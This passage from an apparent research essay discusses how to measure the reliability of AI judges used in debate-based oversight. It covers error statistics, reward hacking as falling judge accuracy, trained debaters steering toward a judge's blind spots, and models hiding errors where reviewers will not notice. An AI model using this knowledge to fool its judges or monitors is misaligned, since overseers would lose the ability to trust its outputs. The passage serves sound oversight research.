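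Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a large change of criterion in model judges. Five models checked restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, each with a correct version and a version that broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of the assistant's work, and others came with accounts as detailed as a long list of checks the assistant claimed to have made. With longer accounts, the judges still rejected almost every bad recommendation (99.3% without an account and 100% with the most detailed one), but they also rejected more good ones. In the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models hardly changed.

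Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the criterion without reducing the detection of errors. The false rejections support the claim that the criterion shifted toward rejecting. It is harder to tell whether sensitivity also fell when a judge catches nearly every error. A judge that rejects 99% of bad recommendations and 58% of good ones has a *d*′ of 2.1. To keep that *d*′ while rejecting 96% of the good ones, it would have to catch 99.995% of the bad ones, and 19 tasks are too few to show whether it does.

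Neither *d*′ nor *c* can replace the repeated readings of step 1, because both are calculated from average acceptance rates. If the noisy judge and the fixed judge both accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, each has a *d*′ of about 1 and a *c* of 0, even though only the fixed judge makes its mistakes on the same 30 questions every time.

### The Matthews correlation

Researchers who follow a judge through training often want a single number. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the truth when both can only be yes or no:

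(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The judge accepts *TP* correct and *FP* wrong solutions, and rejects *TN* wrong and *FN* correct ones. The result is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this number during training. They chose it because it falls whether a solver tricks the judge into accepting wrong solutions or a critic tricks it into rejecting correct ones. The lenient and strict judges in the table above score the same, so one still needs the two acceptance rates to tell which has happened.

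The correlation also depends on how many solutions are correct, though less than accuracy does. A judge that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has a correlation of 0.60 when half of the solutions are correct and 0.41 when 90% are. The correlation can therefore fall because the solver improved, even if the judge hasn't changed. Over the range in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, from roughly 65% to 75% correct, this judge's correlation would fall only from 0.58 to 0.54.

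### Measurements that expire

These numbers all measure a judge on a particular set of debates, and training changes the debates. Trained debaters can steer toward the rare cases that the judge gets wrong, so its error rate can rise even if it would still decide every old transcript the same way.

The remedy is to repeat the four steps on new transcripts at intervals during training. The old transcripts are worth keeping for comparison. If a frozen judge does worse on the new transcripts but the same on the old ones, the drop comes from a change in the debaters. Designers can always collect the questions that trained debaters bring to a judge, as UK AISI notes, but they may not have the correct answers.

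### When nobody knows the answer

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and much of the procedure still works for them. Without an answer key, we can measure noise from repeated readings, get *b* from the reversed verdicts, and see how strongly the judge responds to a style by moving it from one side to the other. However, we need an answer key to measure the answer pull.

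Suppose a judge chooses answer A over answer B with log-odds of 1. A could be true, with a margin of 1 and no answer pull, or B could be true, with the same margin and a pull of 2 toward A. Both cases would produce the same verdict rates across all repeats and swaps. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a sound judgment from a truth-correlated error using only the judge's behaviour on that question, and have to look for indirect evidence.

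The most common substitute is a set of held-out questions whose answers someone can check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest questions that an expert can answer and the judge can't, or finished research projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends. The main weakness, which they also point out, is that measuring how well results carry over to a task requires being able to evaluate that task. A seat bias may well carry over, since the seats are the same in every task. An answer pull is specific to a particular answer, so a test can at best show how common such pulls are and which kinds of false answer tend to have them. If none turns up in 300 questions, the rate for similar questions is probably below 1%, but trained debaters may look for the exceptions.

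Checkable questions may also make the judge look more reliable than it is, because people can answer some of them from their own knowledge, as they probably did in the experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed.

A second substitute is more expensive judgment, such as that of the team of experts mentioned earlier, but comparing the judge with the experts misses any error they share. If the judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the experts on 10%, they will disagree on 26% when their errors are independent but on only 10% when the judge shares all of the experts' errors, so shared errors make the judge look more reliable.

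Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for using experts because model judges share so many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that ten model judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and Kohli's nine provided as much as 2.2. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined three language models' verdicts on 84 cases that one judge had gotten confidently wrong. The models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. If several models are biased toward the same answer, checking them against each other would almost always miss it.

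Researchers who plant errors don't need an answer key, because they know what they changed. This method suits questions too hard to answer from scratch, and it can be used on the judge's real task. However, it shows only whether the judge catches errors that somebody thought of. Chen and colleagues always left the evidence against a bad recommendation in view, so we can learn little about hidden flaws from their judges' near-perfect detection. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those of people, and expect training for approval to concentrate the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

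They propose having one team prompt a model to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with help from models, tries to find them. This exercise comes closer to what trained debaters do, particularly if the hiding team can practise against the judge. It still can't reveal a falsehood that both teams believe.
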